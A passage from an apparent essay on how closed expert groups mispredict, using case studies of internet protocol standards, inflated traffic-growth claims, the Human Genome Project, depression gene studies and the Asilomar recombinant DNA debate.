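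Running code means software that works on real machines. The computers at the first four ARPANET sites had different operating systems and byte sizes, so a protocol that relied on a mistaken assumption was likely to fail as soon as two sites tried it. The engineers also used the network for their own work, so they noticed failures quickly. A faulty program failed regardless of its author's reputation. But a working program shows only that a design suits the present network, not that it will cope with a network a thousand times larger or that an alternative nobody has built would be worse.

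### TCP/IP against OSI

The internet's main protocols are IP, which gets packets from one network to another, and TCP, which checks that they all arrive and puts them in order. Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn published the original design in 1974. *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) describes how a rival design nearly replaced it. Cerf led an international group that wanted to send each packet independently, without first setting up a connection. IBM and Europe's telephone monopolies preferred a design that imitated a telephone call. In 1975 the telephone industry's standards committee rejected the group's proposal as too risky and untested. Cerf resigned as the group's chairman and went to ARPA, where he and Kahn developed TCP/IP with a small community of contractors.

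Many of Cerf's former colleagues joined Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a much broader project that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) started in 1977. ISO published the overall OSI model in 1984, and by the middle of the decade worldwide adoption of OSI looked inevitable. IBM, Honeywell and Digital Equipment Corporation had invested heavily in it, as had governments across Europe, North America and Asia. In 1985 the US National Research Council advised the Defense Department to move gradually from TCP/IP to OSI. The department accepted the advice, although it had funded TCP/IP. In 1988 the Commerce Department told federal agencies to buy only OSI-compliant computers after August 1990.

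These forecasts were wrong. By the mid-1990s TCP/IP was the world's standard and OSI had collapsed. Russell mainly blames OSI's openness. Anyone interested could take part, including IBM, whose representatives skilfully steered discussions to suit its business. The computer and telephone engineers could not agree on how to send packets, so they included both methods, which made the standard larger and more complicated. Each part had to pass four stages of approval. Charles Bachman, OSI's first chairman, had worried in 1978 that so many rival companies and countries might never agree.

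TCP/IP was also cheap and already available. ARPA and another defence agency paid researchers to build it into popular operating systems, such as Berkeley's version of Unix. On 1 January 1983 ARPA stopped supporting the ARPANET's old protocol, so its contractors had to adopt TCP/IP to stay connected. The TCP/IP standards were free to anyone, whereas companies had to buy paper copies of OSI's standards from ISO, one at a time. In *OSI*, a reply to Russell on an internet history mailing list, Chiappa (2013) calls Russell's account fairly accurate but puts more weight on TCP/IP's head start. People join a network to reach other people, so a larger network attracts more newcomers.

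The small group was therefore right partly because it had better evidence, a working network, and partly because it had the money and power to make its prediction come true. *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (Crocker, 2026) quotes Andrew Sullivan's summary of another of Russell's arguments, that TCP/IP's designers had only one customer to satisfy, the Defense Department. OSI's engineers were also experts, and some had worked with Cerf, so the episode was not a simple contest between insiders and outsiders.

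Many OSI supporters had private doubts well before official policy changed. In 1989 one of them, Brian Carpenter, gave a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" and received the only standing ovation he ever got at a technical conference. Two years later the French network designer Louis Pouzin observed that governments and companies still always recommended OSI, even though products based on TCP were quicker and easier to install. Public support for OSI may have hidden private doubt, as in Kuran's account of Eastern Europe.

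Success may have made the internet's engineers less willing to learn from OSI. By 1992 the internet's routing and addressing were reaching limits that the designers of TCP/IP had not foreseen. Several leaders recommended that the community consider some of OSI's protocols. Hundreds of engineers at an IETF meeting protested loudly and then removed their leaders. Russell sees this as prejudice against anything from OSI. Dave Crocker, who helped to run the IETF at the time, calls this a gross mischaracterisation in his reply to Russell (Crocker, 2013, in *OSI*). He thinks OSI's protocol had a reasonable chance, and that the engineers were angry because a board had chosen it before the community finished comparing the options. His account is first-hand but comes from one side of the dispute. The community defined its own replacement, IPv6, in 1996, and 17 years later it carried only about 1%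 of internet traffic.

### "Doubling every 100 days"

The engineers had good public data on traffic until the mid-1990s. The US National Science Foundation funded the internet's American backbone, the high-capacity links that carry traffic between regions. Its published statistics showed traffic doubling about once a year in the early 1990s. Private companies then took over the backbone and kept their traffic figures private. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, concluded in 2001 that there had been no real data since 1995.

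Internet traffic began growing much faster just as the public data disappeared. Web browsers and flat monthly fees brought in millions of new users, and traffic grew about 100-fold during 1995 and 1996, doubling roughly every 110 days. A claim that traffic doubled every 100 days would have been nearly right at the time.

In a 2002 Wall Street Journal article, *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, Dreazen traces the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days to UUNET, an internet provider owned by the telecommunications company WorldCom. The claim first formally appeared in a 1997 paper by Inktomi, a software company, which cited UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell. The next year, the US Commerce Department published *The Emerging Digital Economy* (Margherio, Henry and colleagues, 1998). Its introduction gives the doubling as a fact, and a later chapter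 calls it UUNET's estimate, but the endnotes for both passages lead to the Inktomi paper. The Associated Press then reported the figure with the attribution "the government said".

The claim gained authority at each step, although nobody had added any evidence. Newspaper readers had no way to see that the growth rate came from one company with a stake in the answer. Clarke feared this kind of double counting in AI timelines.

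The claim may originally have been about UUNET's own network rather than the whole internet. Odlyzko, a mathematician who became the claim's main critic, wrote in a 2010 mailing-list post (Odlyzko, in *off-topic*) that O'Dell and WorldCom's John Sidgmore had mostly been talking about the capacity of UUNET's network. Jessica Yu, a former UUNET engineer, remembered a claim about UUNET's traffic, based on statistics from a limited period. She argued in the same discussion (Yu, 2010, in *off-topic*) that a poor forecast from imperfect data did not prove deliberate deception. Either explanation might excuse the original statement, but neither fits a later one. In September 2000, UUNET's chief operating officer, Kevin Boyne, told the Washington Post that internet usage had doubled every three months for the past five years.

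### What Odlyzko measured

Andrew Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman worked at the telephone company AT&T's research laboratories. In *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998), they pointed out that Sidgmore's own figures were hard to reconcile. He had said in one interview that WorldCom's internet revenue was about doubling each year while the bandwidth of UUNET's links was growing tenfold, yet UUNET had not recently cut its prices.

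In *Internet growth*, a paper from about 2001, Odlyzko reported that traffic on US backbones had roughly doubled every year since 1997. He used "doubling" for anything from 70% to 150% growth a year, because most providers released no statistics and much of his evidence was indirect, but he had exact figures for a few networks. On the link that carried data from the United States to Switzerland's academic network, traffic grew at a steady 88% a year from May 1996 to February 2001. When the operators tripled the capacity of this badly congested link in December 1998, traffic rose only briefly above its trend, without showing the unsatisfied demand that telecommunications companies were counting on.

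Other estimates were mostly close to Odlyzko's. The consulting firm RHK put growth at about 200% a year. J. P. Morgan and McKinsey put it near 100%, but their study relied partly on Coffman and Odlyzko's work, so it was not fully independent. Even RHK's estimate was far below the more than 1,000% a year that the popular claim implied.

The difference becomes enormous over time. Four years contain 1,461 days, so the two rates give

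2^(1461/100) ≈ 25,000 and 2^4 = 16.

In December 1996, US backbones carried about 1,500 terabytes a month. Four years later they carried an estimated 20,000 to 35,000, or 13 to 23 times as much. If traffic had doubled every 100 days, the backbones would have carried more than 37 million terabytes a month.

Simple arithmetic was enough to show that the claim was absurd. Odlyzko took the roughly 15 terabytes that the backbone carried each month at the end of 1994 and calculated how much it would have carried after doubling every three months for six years. With 500 million internet users, each would have been receiving about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. That is enough for reasonably good video, but most users had modems that ran at 28,000 bits per second at most, and they used them for less than an hour a day.

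### Why few people checked

In 2010 Odlyzko asked members of the North American Network Operators' Group what they had believed during the boom. Young (2010) quotes his summary of their answers in *off-topic*, a reply to the group's mailing list. People who had entered the industry late or worked for small providers generally took the growth claim seriously. One had seen a company's traffic grow 1,000-fold in two years, and people who had seen such growth often assumed it was typical. Most were too busy keeping their own networks running to think much about the whole internet.

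Veterans of the large networks were sure by the late 1990s that UUNET's growth claim was false. They had no access to UUNET's records, but they could watch the traffic it exchanged with their own networks, and they heard about its business from salespeople and equipment suppliers. They dismissed UUNET's figures in private but did not challenge them in public. Several said they had kept quiet out of loyalty, because it felt wrong to criticise a member of a small, select group in front of outsiders. The head office of Genuity, another large provider, feared that disputing the claim would make people suspect the company of losing customers to its rivals.

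The claim was also useful inside companies, because engineers could ask for bigger budgets without detailed justification if the internet was exploding. At the end of 2000, managers of AT&T's own internet service were telling customers that internet traffic was growing tenfold each year. They had not heard of the research that Odlyzko and Coffman had done for the same company. Odlyzko met them and convinced them that traffic was only doubling each year. AT&T's own traffic was growing about fourfold a year, so its market share was rising fast, but many people at the meeting seemed disappointed. Some had believed in the explosive growth, and the story that AT&T was falling behind had helped them get money from head office.

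The problem was closer to reputational lock-in than to a pure information cascade, because the veterans had evidence against the claim and believed that evidence. An anonymous survey of engineers at large networks in 1999 would probably have exposed the error. Investors instead heard from UUNET, from stock analysts and from public officials who had no data of their own. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* reports that network operators treated their traffic data as trade secrets, so analysts had to piece together the market's size from incomplete and sometimes inaccurate figures.

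Investors could still have noticed a public contradiction. Global Crossing, which also built large fibre networks, said traffic was doubling each year, while WorldCom spoke of tenfold growth. Odlyzko (2010), in *Bubbles, gullibility, and other challenges for economics, psychology, sociology, and information sciences*, concludes that gullibility is the main cause of bubbles. Gullibility helps explain why investors believed UUNET, but they also heard little from anyone else, partly because the veterans stayed silent.

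### The fibre glut

The claim influenced how much capacity companies built. When James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, discussed its results for the third quarter of 2000 with financial analysts, he told them that traffic was doubling every three or four months. He cited this as proof that the supply of American fibre could not meet demand within the next few years, which was a reasonable conclusion if the claim was true. According to Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, the capacity of US long-distance fibre grew about 500-fold from the end of 1997 to the end of 2001. Companies laid five times as many miles of fibre, and better equipment let each strand carry 100 times as much data. If traffic had grown 25,000-fold, it would have grown 50 times as much as capacity. It grew only about 16-fold, so capacity grew about 30 times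 as much as traffic.

Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported in 2001 that companies had spent $35 billion in two years to lay 100 million miles of fibre worldwide. By 2002, according to Dreazen, only 2.7% of the fibre in the United States was in use, and the price of bandwidth had fallen by an average of 65% in each of the previous two years. These percentages overstate the waste, because digging the trench costs much more than adding spare strands to a cable. Mark Bruneau, a consultant, estimated that telephone and network companies' total spending from 1997 to 2002 exceeded what demand justified by at least $70 billion, according to Mondaq's *FNUSA publishes report on the $70 billion fiber optic mistake*.

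Most of the long-distance data companies went bankrupt, including Global Crossing and WorldCom. The false growth rate was only one cause. WorldCom had also committed accounting fraud, and many companies had built almost identical networks to compete for the same customers. Kevin Werbach, a former official of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told Dreazen that blaming UUNET was like blaming the man who fired the starting pistol for the sprinters' deaths. Reed Hundt, a former FCC chairman, said that the markets had accepted the claim without question, but he had repeated a version of it himself in a book published in 2000.

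Odlyzko observed that total revenue from telecommunications services kept rising through the crash, while equipment suppliers suffered badly. Users benefited from the cheap capacity left behind. The error had also led some people to expect a permanent shortage of bandwidth and design elaborate ways to ration it, when customers mostly wanted fast, lightly loaded links.

### Forecasts of a new society

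Other people in and around the internet community made broader predictions. John Perry Barlow, a former lyricist for the Grateful Dead, had helped found the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. On 8 February 1996 he published *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* to protest a new US law that restricted indecent material on the internet. Barlow told governments that they had no moral right to rule the internet and no means of enforcement that its users had reason to fear.

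The US Supreme Court struck down the main restrictions on indecent material in 1997, which pleased Barlow's supporters but also showed that online freedom still depended on governments and their courts. In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia, and China built a vast system for filtering foreign websites. Barlow's forecast about enforcement was therefore wrong. His more technical claim, that people could copy and distribute any creation without limit at no cost, has nearly come true. When an interviewer asked in 2004 about his earlier optimism, he replied that everyone gets older and smarter.

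"The Long Boom", a 1997 cover story in Wired by Peter Schwartz and Peter Leyden, describes the years from 1980 to 2020 as if they were already history. Margherio and colleagues cited it, alongside sceptical economists, in the same report that repeated the traffic claim. Schwartz and Leyden thought that the world economy could eventually double every dozen years. At that rate it would have grown almost fourfold between 1997 and 2020, but it only roughly doubled. They also described people reaching Mars in 2020. They were right that the internet would spread across the world and that billions of people would become better off. The share of people in extreme poverty fell from more than a quarter to about a tenth.

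The article also lists ten developments that could end the boom, including a new cold war between the United States and China, an aggressive nationalist Russia, a rise in terrorism and an uncontrollable plague. Several of these at least partly came true, so the list has proved more accurate than the main story. But Schwartz and Leyden gave no probabilities, and a forecast that includes both a boom and the reasons it might fail is very hard to score.

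Fred Turner, a media historian at Stanford, showed in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006) how closely the people behind such forecasts were connected. Many of them knew one another through Stewart Brand, who had published the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to tools and ideas for the communes of the late 1960s. Brand later co-founded the WELL, an early online community that Barlow joined, and the Global Business Network, a consultancy, with Schwartz and others. Kevin Kelly, Wired's first executive editor, had edited one of Brand's magazines.

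Turner argues that these gatherings let people from different professions develop a shared way of talking about technology, which they then took back to their own audiences. A reader in 1997 could have found similar ideas in a magazine, a consultant's scenario and a campaigner's manifesto without realising that they came from one social network. Turner establishes these connections but does not measure how much they influenced anyone's forecasts. Selection by belief probably also contributed to the similarity, since a magazine that celebrated the digital revolution would have attracted few writers who doubted that it was happening.

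### Metcalfe eats his column

Robert Metcalfe had co-invented Ethernet, the standard way to connect computers within a building, and wrote a column for the trade magazine InfoWorld. In December 1995 he predicted that the internet would "catastrophically collapse" in 1996. Traffic was then growing about tenfold a year, and he doubted that the network could cope. Like UUNET's executives, who saw the same growth and predicted that it would continue, he assumed that an exceptional period was the new normal.

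The internet had serious failures in 1996, including a 19-hour outage at America Online in August, but it did not collapse as a whole. Metcalfe had promised to eat his words if he was wrong. At a World Wide Web conference in April 1997, 16 months after the forecast, he blended his printed column with some liquid and swallowed it in front of the audience. He had named a year and an event that everyone could observe, so he had little room to claim that he had been nearly right. UUNET's claim had no end date, and its executives were still repeating it more than three years after it had stopped being true.

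### What daily use could not test

Most predictions about the internet's future were not tested as clearly as Metcalfe's. The engineers had even been wrong about some of the benefits of their own invention. According to Odlyzko, the ARPANET's planners expected packet switching to make networks more reliable than the telephone system and to use their lines more efficiently. By 2001 neither had happened. Email, which the planners had not considered necessary, became the network's most important service for two decades. These mistakes did little harm, because users could adopt whatever worked without waiting for anyone to revise a forecast.

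In his 1992 slides, Clark, a member of the community himself, said that the IETF was good at responding to short-term reality, building things that worked and "calling bad stuff bad", but bad at setting long-term direction. Security was his main example. He correctly expected the attacks of the day to become commonplace. He also thought that people would be unwilling to connect to the internet without better protection, but billions of people connected anyway.

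An engineer who doubted a new protocol could run it and see whether the packets arrived, whatever its designer's reputation. Nobody could test a claim about total traffic that way, because the data belonged to companies that often gained from keeping it private. The bankruptcies that exposed the error came years later. Predictions about governments or the world economy took decades to settle, and many were too vague to settle at all. Running code also could not show how serious the security danger was, and Clark asked his audience how they could even agree on that.

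## Genome researchers: gene counts, promised cures and feared hazards

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with the aim of reading the human genome, the roughly three billion chemical letters of DNA in one set of human chromosomes. Like the internet's engineers, its scientists did well at a technical task they could check as they went along, and they finished in April 2003, two years early. They did much worse at predicting what the genome would contain and what doctors would do with it. Most specialists expected far more genes than there are, and the project's leaders expected faster progress against common diseases. Psychiatric researchers also spent years studying supposed depression genes that turned out to be no more relevant to depression than other genes. In the 1970s, molecular biologists had feared that combining DNA from different species would create new diseases, but as far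 as anyone knows, it has not.

### A small leadership and its critics

A few well-known biologists first campaigned for the project. In 1985 Robert Sinsheimer, chancellor of the University of California, Santa Cruz, invited about a dozen scientists to discuss sequencing the human genome. The next year the Nobel laureate Renato Dulbecco argued that sequencing would speed up cancer research, and Charles DeLisi began a programme at the US Department of Energy, which had long studied how radiation damages genes. James Watson, who had discovered the structure of DNA with Francis Crick, led the work at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, until 1992. Francis Collins, who had helped to find the gene for cystic fibrosis, took over in 1993.

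Some of these people had known one another for years. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, the former NIH director Fredrickson (1991) lists Watson and Sinsheimer among the participants in a 1975 conference on the hazards of genetic engineering. Paul Berg, who organised the conference, had earlier worked in Dulbecco's laboratory.

American taxpayers paid for most of the project through NIH and the Department of Energy. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for most of Britain's share, which was about a third of the sequence. In *Gene Sweepstakes (GeneSweep)*, Ledbetter and Utz put the worldwide cost at roughly $3 billion.

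Many biologists objected to the project. David Botstein, a leading geneticist, warned in 1986 that it would tie young scientists to a huge routine task. In 1990 the biochemist Martin Rechsteiner organised a letter-writing campaign against it. Bernard Davis and his colleagues at Harvard Medical School argued that most of the genome doesn't code for proteins, and that the money would achieve more if it were spent on ordinary grants for studying particular genes. But the project's supporters listened to some critics. Botstein sat on the National Research Council committee that endorsed the project in 1988, and its chairman, Bruce Alberts, had written against big science. The committee recommended mapping the genome and studying simpler organisms first, and the project largely followed that plan.

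### Betting on the number of genes

In May 2000, at a conference at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, the British bioinformatician Ewan Birney began taking bets on how many protein-coding genes the human genome contained. The first bets ranged from 27,462 to 153,478, according to Progress Educational Trust's *scientists place bets on human genes*. By April 2003 Birney had more than 460 bets, some above 200,000. Cristianini and Hahn explain that the price of a bet rose from $1 in 2000 to $5 in 2001 and $20 in 2002 because people who waited could see more of the sequence.

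Lee Rowen of the Institute for Systems Biology won with a bet of 25,947 genes, when the official count was 24,847. The count is now about 20,000, so even the winning bet was roughly 30% too high. Progress Educational Trust reports that only a handful of entrants bet on fewer than 30,000. If each specialist had been equally likely to guess too high or too low, about 230 of the 460 bets would have been too low.

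The specialists shared several reasons for guessing high. In the 1980s the biologist Walter Gilbert had divided the length of the genome by a typical gene length of 30,000 letters:

3,000,000,000 ÷ 30,000 = 100,000 genes.

Other people repeated the figure until it seemed established. In 1992 the NIH director, Bernadine Healy, told Congress that scientists estimated "well over 100,000 genes". The genome actually has about one gene for every 150,000 letters. Rowen came close because her laboratory had struggled to sequence a gene 1.8 million letters long. She searched the public database for other very large genes and concluded that the average gene was bigger than people thought, so the genome had room for fewer of them.

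Another reason, Birney recalled, was that a tiny worm with about 1,000 cells had turned out to have roughly 20,000 genes, and most people assumed that a human must need many more. That assumption was wrong, partly because human cells can cut and join the copy of a single gene in different ways to make several proteins.

Better evidence was available from the first day of the conference, when Hugues Roest-Crollius, a French researcher, described his team's work on a pufferfish. They had counted the stretches of human DNA that resembled the fish's DNA and divided the total by the average number of such stretches in a known human gene. An average of 3.18, from one set of known genes, gave an estimate of about 27,000 genes, and an average of 2.58, from another set, gave somewhat more than 30,000. Birney remembered thinking, "This guy's mad!" Estimates based on two already sequenced human chromosomes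 were also fairly low, at 35,000 to 40,000.

Some scientists had expected fewer than 100,000 genes. In a post on the blog Sandwalk (2007), the biochemist Larry Moran complained that embarrassed scientists exaggerated the old estimates to make it seem that everyone had been wrong. In the 1960s the geneticist Hermann Muller had put the maximum at about 30,000, because with many more genes people would accumulate harmful mutations faster than natural selection could remove them. The bets suggest that few genome specialists gave this argument much weight.

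GeneSweep is mainly a case of correlated error. The guesses were widely scattered, like the physicists' bets on the Trinity test, so the bettors probably did little copying. But most guesses rested on the same few assumptions, and some people probably double-counted Gilbert's figure because it was repeated. There was no sign of reputational lock-in. John Quackenbush, who had bet on 118,253 genes, cheerfully said that his number was sure to be wrong and he would choose a different one next time. In February 2001 the project's scientists published an estimate of 30,000 to 40,000 genes. Birney's explanation was that scientists fall back on gossip and speculation when they lack data, and that their estimates improve quickly once they have it.

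### Promised cures

In a lecture published in 1999, Collins imagined a doctor's appointment in 2010. John, a 23-year-old smoker with high cholesterol, takes a set of genetic tests. They show that his risk is 2.5 times the usual level for heart disease, four times for colon cancer and six times for lung cancer. After seeing the results, he decides to quit smoking. In June 2000, when the project announced its draft of the genome, Collins said that treatment might be completely transformed in another 15 or 20 years. He and the geneticist Victor McKusick published more specific forecasts in a medical journal in 2001.

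| Forecast by Collins and McKusick | Expected by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that predict up to a dozen common conditions | 2010 | Companies sold such tests, but most predicted little |
| Gene-based drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure and other common diseases | 2020 | Few; the most successful new diabetes drugs came from hormone research older than the project |
| Cancer treatment matched to the genetics of the tumour | 2020 | Routine for some cancers, including lung cancer and melanoma |
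| Genetic tests to choose the right drug | 2020 | Common for certain cancer drugs, much less so elsewhere |
| Transformed diagnosis and treatment of mental illness | 2020 | Not yet |

Collins reviewed the first decade himself in the journal *Nature* in 2010. He wrote that the consequences for medicine had so far been modest, and that the project had not directly affected most people's health care. He also listed real gains, such as new cancer drugs and a test that showed which breast cancer patients needed chemotherapy. In the project's defence, he cited a supposed law of technology, that people overestimate its effects in the short term and underestimate them in the long term. Tetlock's experts made a similar defence, which nobody can test unless it includes a new date.

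The forecasts failed mainly because they assumed that a few powerful genes lie behind common diseases. Collins and many of his colleagues had made their names by finding single genes behind rare diseases such as cystic fibrosis, and John's imaginary test results reflect the same assumption about common ones. Large studies became possible in about 2007 and found hundreds of relevant variants, but each one usually changed a person's risk by only a tenth or a fifth. If a man has a 20% chance of heart disease, a variant that raises his risk by a tenth brings it to 22%, which would hardly change his treatment. A study published in 2010, which followed more than 19,000 women for about 12 years, found that a score based on 101 variants did not improve on predictions from ordinary risk factors such as blood pressure and cholesterol.

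Michael Joyner, a physician at the Mayo Clinic, and Nigel Paneth, an epidemiologist, became the best-known critics of these promises. In articles from 2015 on, they argued that genetic tests add little to what doctors learn from a patient's age, weight and family history, and that the promised improvement in public health had not arrived. They also doubted that people would change their habits after a test. In support of this, a 2016 review of 18 studies found that people who learned their genetic risks were no more likely to quit smoking than people who did not. With the statistician John Ioannidis, Joyner and Paneth argued that big research ideas can become so entrenched that funders keep paying for them despite poor results. All three had an interest in the debate because their fields compete with genomics for funding.

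Several important treatments have arrived since then. Sickle cell disease results from a one-letter error in a haemoglobin gene, which makes red blood cells stiff and causes attacks of severe pain. In 2007 and 2008, studies that searched the whole genome linked another gene, BCL11A, to how much fetal haemoglobin adults make. Fetal haemoglobin does not have the error, but BCL11A largely switches off its production after birth. Casgevy uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disable this switch in a patient's own blood stem cells. British and American regulators approved it in late 2023, after 29 of 31 patients in the main trial had gone at least a year without a severe attack. It costs $2.2 million in the United States and requires chemotherapy. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby's rare liver disorder with a gene-editing drug that scientists had designed in about six months for his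 mutation.

Finding a faulty gene did not lead quickly to a cure. Scientists had known the cause of sickle cell disease since the 1950s, and for cystic fibrosis it took 30 years to get from the gene to a drug combination that suits about 90% of patients. Joyner and Paneth's criticism still mostly holds for common diseases, though less completely than in 2015. Scores that combine millions of variants can now identify the 8% of people whose inherited risk of heart disease is at least three times that of everyone else. A reader of the 2001 forecasts would have been right to expect gene-based medicine, but much later than forecast and at first mostly for rare diseases and cancer.

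Selection by belief fits this case best. People who thought the genome would transform medicine campaigned for the project and then ran it, while doubters such as Davis worked on other things. Politicians and journalists therefore heard mostly from believers, who needed Congress to renew their funding each year. Joyner, Paneth and Ioannidis describe something like reputational lock-in among institutions, but Collins's own review is evidence that he was not strongly locked in.

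### Genes for depression

Depression researchers made a similar assumption about powerful genes. In candidate-gene studies, they chose a gene whose function seemed relevant, then compared people who carried different versions of it. They often chose the gene for the serotonin transporter, the protein that many antidepressants block. A 2003 study of 847 young New Zealanders reported that stressful events were more likely to lead to depression in people with a short version of this gene. Hundreds of papers on the gene followed.

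The samples were much too small. For an 80% chance of detecting a variant that explains a share r² of the differences between people, at the usual standard of statistical significance, a study needs roughly

n = 7.85 / r²

participants. The common variants that researchers have since linked to depression explain about 0.01% of the differences or less, so detecting one would take at least 78,500 people. A sample of 847 could reliably detect only effects about 90 times as large.

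Small studies still produce positive results, but most of them are false. Suppose researchers test 1,000 possible links, of which ten are real. If each test has a 20% chance of detecting a real link and a 5% chance of a false alarm, they will find about two real links and 50 false ones. If journals mainly publish positive results, readers will see most of these 52 findings and few of the failures. Laramie Duncan and Matthew Keller found signs of this in a 2011 review of a decade of psychiatric studies that combined candidate genes with life experiences. Of the studies that tested a new idea, 96% reported a positive result, compared with 27% of the attempts to repeat an earlier finding.

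In 2019 Richard Border, Keller and their co-authors tested the 18 genes that depression researchers had studied most, in samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. They registered their analyses in advance so that they could not pick a method after seeing the results. They found no clear evidence that the commonly studied variants of these genes affected depression, alone or in combination with experiences such as childhood trauma. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly linked to depression than other genes. They also showed that errors in recording who was depressed were unlikely to explain the result. They concluded that the early hypotheses were wrong and that most of the reported links were probably false.

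By then many geneticists had changed their methods. They searched the whole genome instead of choosing a gene in advance, accepted only results that chance would produce less than once in 20 million tests, and pooled their data to get large enough samples. By the formula above, detecting a variant that explains 0.01% of the differences under this stricter standard requires about 400,000 people. A pooled study of depression in 2013 found nothing that met the standard. One in 2018 found 44 regions of the genome linked to depression, and one in 2025, with more than 680,000 people with depression, found nearly 700 variants. The geneticists had been right that depression is partly inherited, but wrong about which genes mattered and how strongly.

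The correction was slow. A 2009 analysis of 14 studies had already found no support for the New Zealand result, but a broader one in 2011 supported it, and the argument continued for years. Many scientists had built careers on these genes, so reputational lock-in probably contributed. Reputational herding may have too, since anyone who studied a famous gene in vain would have made the same mistake as many respected colleagues. Each new study gathered its own evidence, so this was not a true information cascade, but much of the negative evidence never reached other researchers. Shared data largely solved that problem.

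### A feared hazard: recombinant DNA

Three decades before the genome project finished, some of the same biologists were more worried about the dangers of recombinant DNA than excited about cures. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor, heard that Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack called Berg to object. Pollack and Cobb (2022), in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*, recall that Pollack and a colleague also drafted a public warning but never sent it. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment.

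By 1973 a new enzyme had made it easy to join almost any two pieces of DNA. In July 1974 Berg and other leading molecular biologists asked scientists everywhere to pause experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Everyone observed the pause, according to a case study by Katja Grace, who later led the surveys of AI researchers (Grace, 2015, in *The Asilomar Conference*).

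About 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. Berg chose the final list of participants. A group called Science for the People, which included bacterial geneticists, wrote to the conference that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate this work alone, but the participants never formally discussed the letter. The participants also lacked some of the expertise they needed. When Ephraim Anderson, who had dealt with epidemics of gut infections, asked the members of one panel which of them had experience handling epidemic germs, they sheepishly admitted that they probably had too little.

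On the last morning the participants voted by show of hands on a statement the organisers had written overnight. It allowed most experiments to resume under safety rules and ruled out the most dangerous ones. Stanley Cohen, one of the inventors of the technique, protested that he could not support a statement without seeing its wording. Only four or five people voted against it, including Cohen and Watson. The night before, lawyers had warned the scientists about lawsuits and government control, and Fredrickson thinks this made them more determined to unite. A public vote under such pressure is weak evidence of what 150 people privately believed, although some prominent scientists did dissent.

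In 1976 NIH issued detailed rules that required scientists to do riskier experiments in more secure laboratories and to use weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the lab. In 1977 specialists at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut germ. In January 1978 virologists at Ascot in England decided that putting viral DNA into bacteria was no riskier than working with the virus itself, and usually less risky. NIH relaxed its rules that December.

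Scientists also tested the danger directly by putting DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and checking whether it could still cause infection. In the American tests, mice that swallowed the bacteria did not become infected, though injections of some forms of the recombinant DNA did infect mice. The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a private association of elite scientists, ran its own tests with mouse cells. All of its recombinant DNA was less infectious than ordinary polyoma DNA, and most of it was much less so. But EMBO's committee did not discuss the final results until February 1980, more than a year after NIH had relaxed its rules, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025).

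This timing supports an argument by Susan Wright, a historian of science. In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (Wright, 2016), she argues that governments, companies, scientists and sections of the public settled the dispute by pressing their interests, although nobody had resolved the technical problems. Her book *Molecular Politics* (Wright, 1994) covers the meetings at Falmouth and Ascot in a chapter on the politics of risk assessment.

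A good deal of evidence supports this view. Cassata and de Chadarevian found that EMBO planned its experiments partly to reduce regulation, and that from 1976 its committee treated the American rules as the strictest that anyone could need. European scientists feared falling behind the Americans, and in 1977 an EMBO representative told NIH that Europeans were already doing work that its rules still prohibited. The organisers of the Ascot meeting did not officially invite Britain's regulator, whose members included representatives of laboratory workers and the public. American scientists also feared new laws. In September 1977, shortly before NIH's advisers began to relax the rules, Senator Edward Kennedy put off action on his bill to regulate the research, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015).

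Wright explains how the scientists came to agree but does not show that they were wrong. The evidence about K-12 came before the rules changed, and British scientists had presented some of it at Asilomar. Biologists also learned that DNA often moves between species in nature, which made laboratory transfers seem less strange. Still, an outsider in 1978 had reason to be cautious. The scientists' concern in 1974 was probably sincere, because restricting their own work went against their immediate interests, but the later conclusion that the work was safe suited nearly everyone present. Asilomar and its aftermath are therefore mainly a case of selection, though by profession and interest more than by belief, with some social pressure to agree.

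The long record since then is better evidence than either meeting. If laboratories together completed 100,000 years of such work without a serious accident, the accident rate would very probably be below 3 in 100,000 per laboratory-year. Such a record cannot rule out a very rare catastrophe, or one from a different kind of experiment, but it suggests that the original fears about ordinary gene splicing were too high. On this usual account, molecular biologists overestimated the hazards of one technique, and some of their colleagues later overestimated the benefits of another. A simple bias towards optimism cannot explain both mistakes. In each case, experts could easily imagine what might happen but had little evidence of how likely it was.

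Fredrickson thinks it unfair to judge the Asilomar scientists by the later absence of accidents, which they could not have foreseen. Some of their precautions were also useful whether or not recombinant DNA was dangerous. Researchers at the time handled viruses on open tables and sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with only a cotton plug for protection. According to Grace, Berg later counted better physical safety in laboratories among the conference's most important results.

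## What corrects a closed group

In the three historical cases, new facts, such as those the Alsos mission found in Germany, corrected more mistakes than argument did. People who warn of an AI catastrophe need remedies that work before such facts arrive, because the decisive one might be the catastrophe itself. A remedy also has to suit the cause of the mistake. For example, asking junior staff to speak first can prevent a cascade, but it achieves little if everyone joined because they already agreed.

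### Keeping beliefs independent

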